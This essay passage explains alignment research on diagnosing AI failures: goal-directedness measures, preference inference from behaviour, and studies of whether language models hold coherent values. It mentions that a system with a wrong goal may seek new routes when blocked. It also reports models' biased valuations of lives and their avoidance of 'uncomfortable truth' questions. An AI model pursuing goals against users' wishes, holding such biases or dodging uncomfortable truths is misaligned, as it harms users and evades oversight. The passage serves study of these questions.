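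Sometimes both experiments succeed. The dispatch program works well with the current file, so its information was at fault. But a clerk who saw last month's date on the old file would have asked for a newer one, and the designers could have made the program check the date. The designers therefore share the blame with the people who maintain the data.

One of Santoro's own examples shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. He attributes the poor results of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan to incomplete and badly coded hospital records. But the Michigan researchers pointed to Epic's definition of sepsis and to late alerts. Epic's second version also did better than the first at the same four health systems, which suggests that the records were not the main problem.

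Santoro counts proxies as system faults. That assigns responsibility correctly, but the remedy needs to be more specific. The health algorithm that predicted cost needed a different target, and more testing against cost would not have helped.

### A wrong goal or no goal

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, similarly ask whether a failing system is pursuing a wrong goal or no goal at all. The answer matters because a system with a wrong goal may find new ways to reach it when somebody blocks the old ones. Hägele and colleagues studied error-incoherence for much the same reason.

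MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett: it is reasonable to say that something has a goal if this helps to predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, works in three steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and give each outcome a score.
2. For every level of success, from the worst possible to the best, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and its skill.
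3. Take whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does, and calculate how much better it predicts than a uniform guess.

For a single decision among n actions, the result is the average of

ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)

Suppose a mouse stands between two corners, one of which has cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its choice depends just as reliably on where the cheese is.

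The measure can be applied to the clinic's invented records. These scores use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits, and the maximum for ten districts is 3.32:

| Clinic | Possible goal | Mornings on which it met the goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proxy | Visit the neediest district | 29% | 0.20 |
| Bad proxy | Visit the district with the most calls | 98% | 3.12 |
| Old table | Visit the neediest district | 12% | 0.003 |
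| Old table | Visit the district that was neediest 30 days ago | 71% | 1.53 |
| Lottery | Any of these | 10% | 0 |

Mutual information can be high even when a system fails its goal. A clinic that always visits the district after the neediest one has the maximum mutual information with need, but it scores only 0.15 bits for the goal of visiting the neediest district.

The scores depend heavily on which goals the tester tries. If each district is equally likely to be the neediest, a clinic that never leaves district 4 scores 0 for the goal of visiting the neediest district, but the full 3.32 bits for the goal of being in district 4. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation appears fully directed at the goal of taking those actions, so they recommend measuring its effects on the world instead. A low score is also only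 weak evidence that a system has no goal, since the tester may not have thought of the right one.

The researchers have so far tested the measure only in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding a cliff, and the agent's score fell as the researchers made more of its moves random. The score for the official goal also fell when they made that goal easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

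### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

The old-table clinic's fault is that it takes old figures for new ones, but its behaviour is equally consistent with the goal of visiting last month's neediest district. It therefore scores well for a goal that nobody would give it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They were studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make mistakes.

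They describe an agent by a reward R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them. At least four explanations fit a clinic that always goes to last month's neediest district:

| What the program wants | How it chooses |
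|---|---|
| To visit the neediest district | It takes last month's figures for today's |
| To visit last month's neediest district | It always does what it wants most |
| To avoid last month's neediest district | It always does what it wants least |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed procedure |

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and show that preferring simplicity does not help here. The reward and the planner together determine the behaviour, so a program that describes them can't be much shorter than one that describes the behaviour alone. The last three explanations in the table come close to this minimum because each needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines.

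A sensible account of a human being needs more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. It is also easy to reverse both parts of any explanation, what the agent wants and how it plans. An agent that wants the opposite and always plans for the opposite of what it wants behaves exactly the same, and its description is hardly any longer.

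Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts of people are more complicated than the odd ones, but they state this only as a conjecture. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer happens to be short.

Despite this result, testers can still try to diagnose the fault by giving the program current figures. If it then chooses the neediest district, they will naturally conclude that its earlier choice came from outdated figures. Someone could insist that the program still has a different goal and has made a new mistake, and no behaviour would refute this. Testers reject the idea because they assume that mistakes are of familiar kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want.

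For the clinic, the choice of assumption hardly matters, because the repair is the same whatever preferences we attribute to the program. It matters much more when an AI system has to work out what a person wants, or when somebody tries to predict an AI's behaviour in untested situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from choices in multi-round games, explicitly assuming a model of the partner and optimal play in the remaining rounds. It notes that the same action can have a different value under different assumptions, even if the preferences are fixed.

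### Do language models have coherent preferences?

A system with a goal should at least rank outcomes consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, and then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome x a value with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

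Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal number is below the value in brackets. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. A model's preferences form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest models, compared with the quarter expected from random preferences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest value more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems, some of them disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

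Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with different answer options. When GPT-4o had to favour one country, it again ranked some above others. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so for every pair of the 11 countries. In other experiments with five leading models of the time, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

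The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues had also varied the wording, labels and language of their questions, and GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes barely changed, but the model still had to choose in all these checks. If it were truly indifferent, its forced choices should have been close to random and produced many cycles, so something consistent influences them. Training may have taught the model to answer "No preference" on sensitive subjects, so that answer doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally.

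The steady influence may still be weak, even when it produces a large exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates from a curve, a·ln(N) + b, for the value of N lives. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and their values of b differ by 0.46. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about 10 to 1. But if the variances add up to 1, the model would favour one country over the other in only 68% of choices between equal numbers of lives.

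Later work supports both sides. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the choices it had held back. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared 24 models' stated values with their choices in concrete situations. The match improved when models could state that they had no preference but still had to choose in the concrete situations. When they could also stay neutral in those situations, many did so consistently, and the match fell to about zero or below.

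*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about the content of a choice from indifference to irrelevant features of the question. A model can have the first without the second, though people tend to confuse them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies when they asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results give little evidence of whether models have their own, but they are a warning to anyone who builds an agent that shops for a user.

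Choices with consequences are better evidence of a goal than answers to a questionnaire. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose. They had similar preferences, and all of them strongly avoided questions that scored high for "uncomfortable truth". These results make it harder to dismiss the preferences as an accident of wording. But the models could avoid the same questions because their training was similar, and avoiding questions is very different from pursuing a goal against users' wishes.
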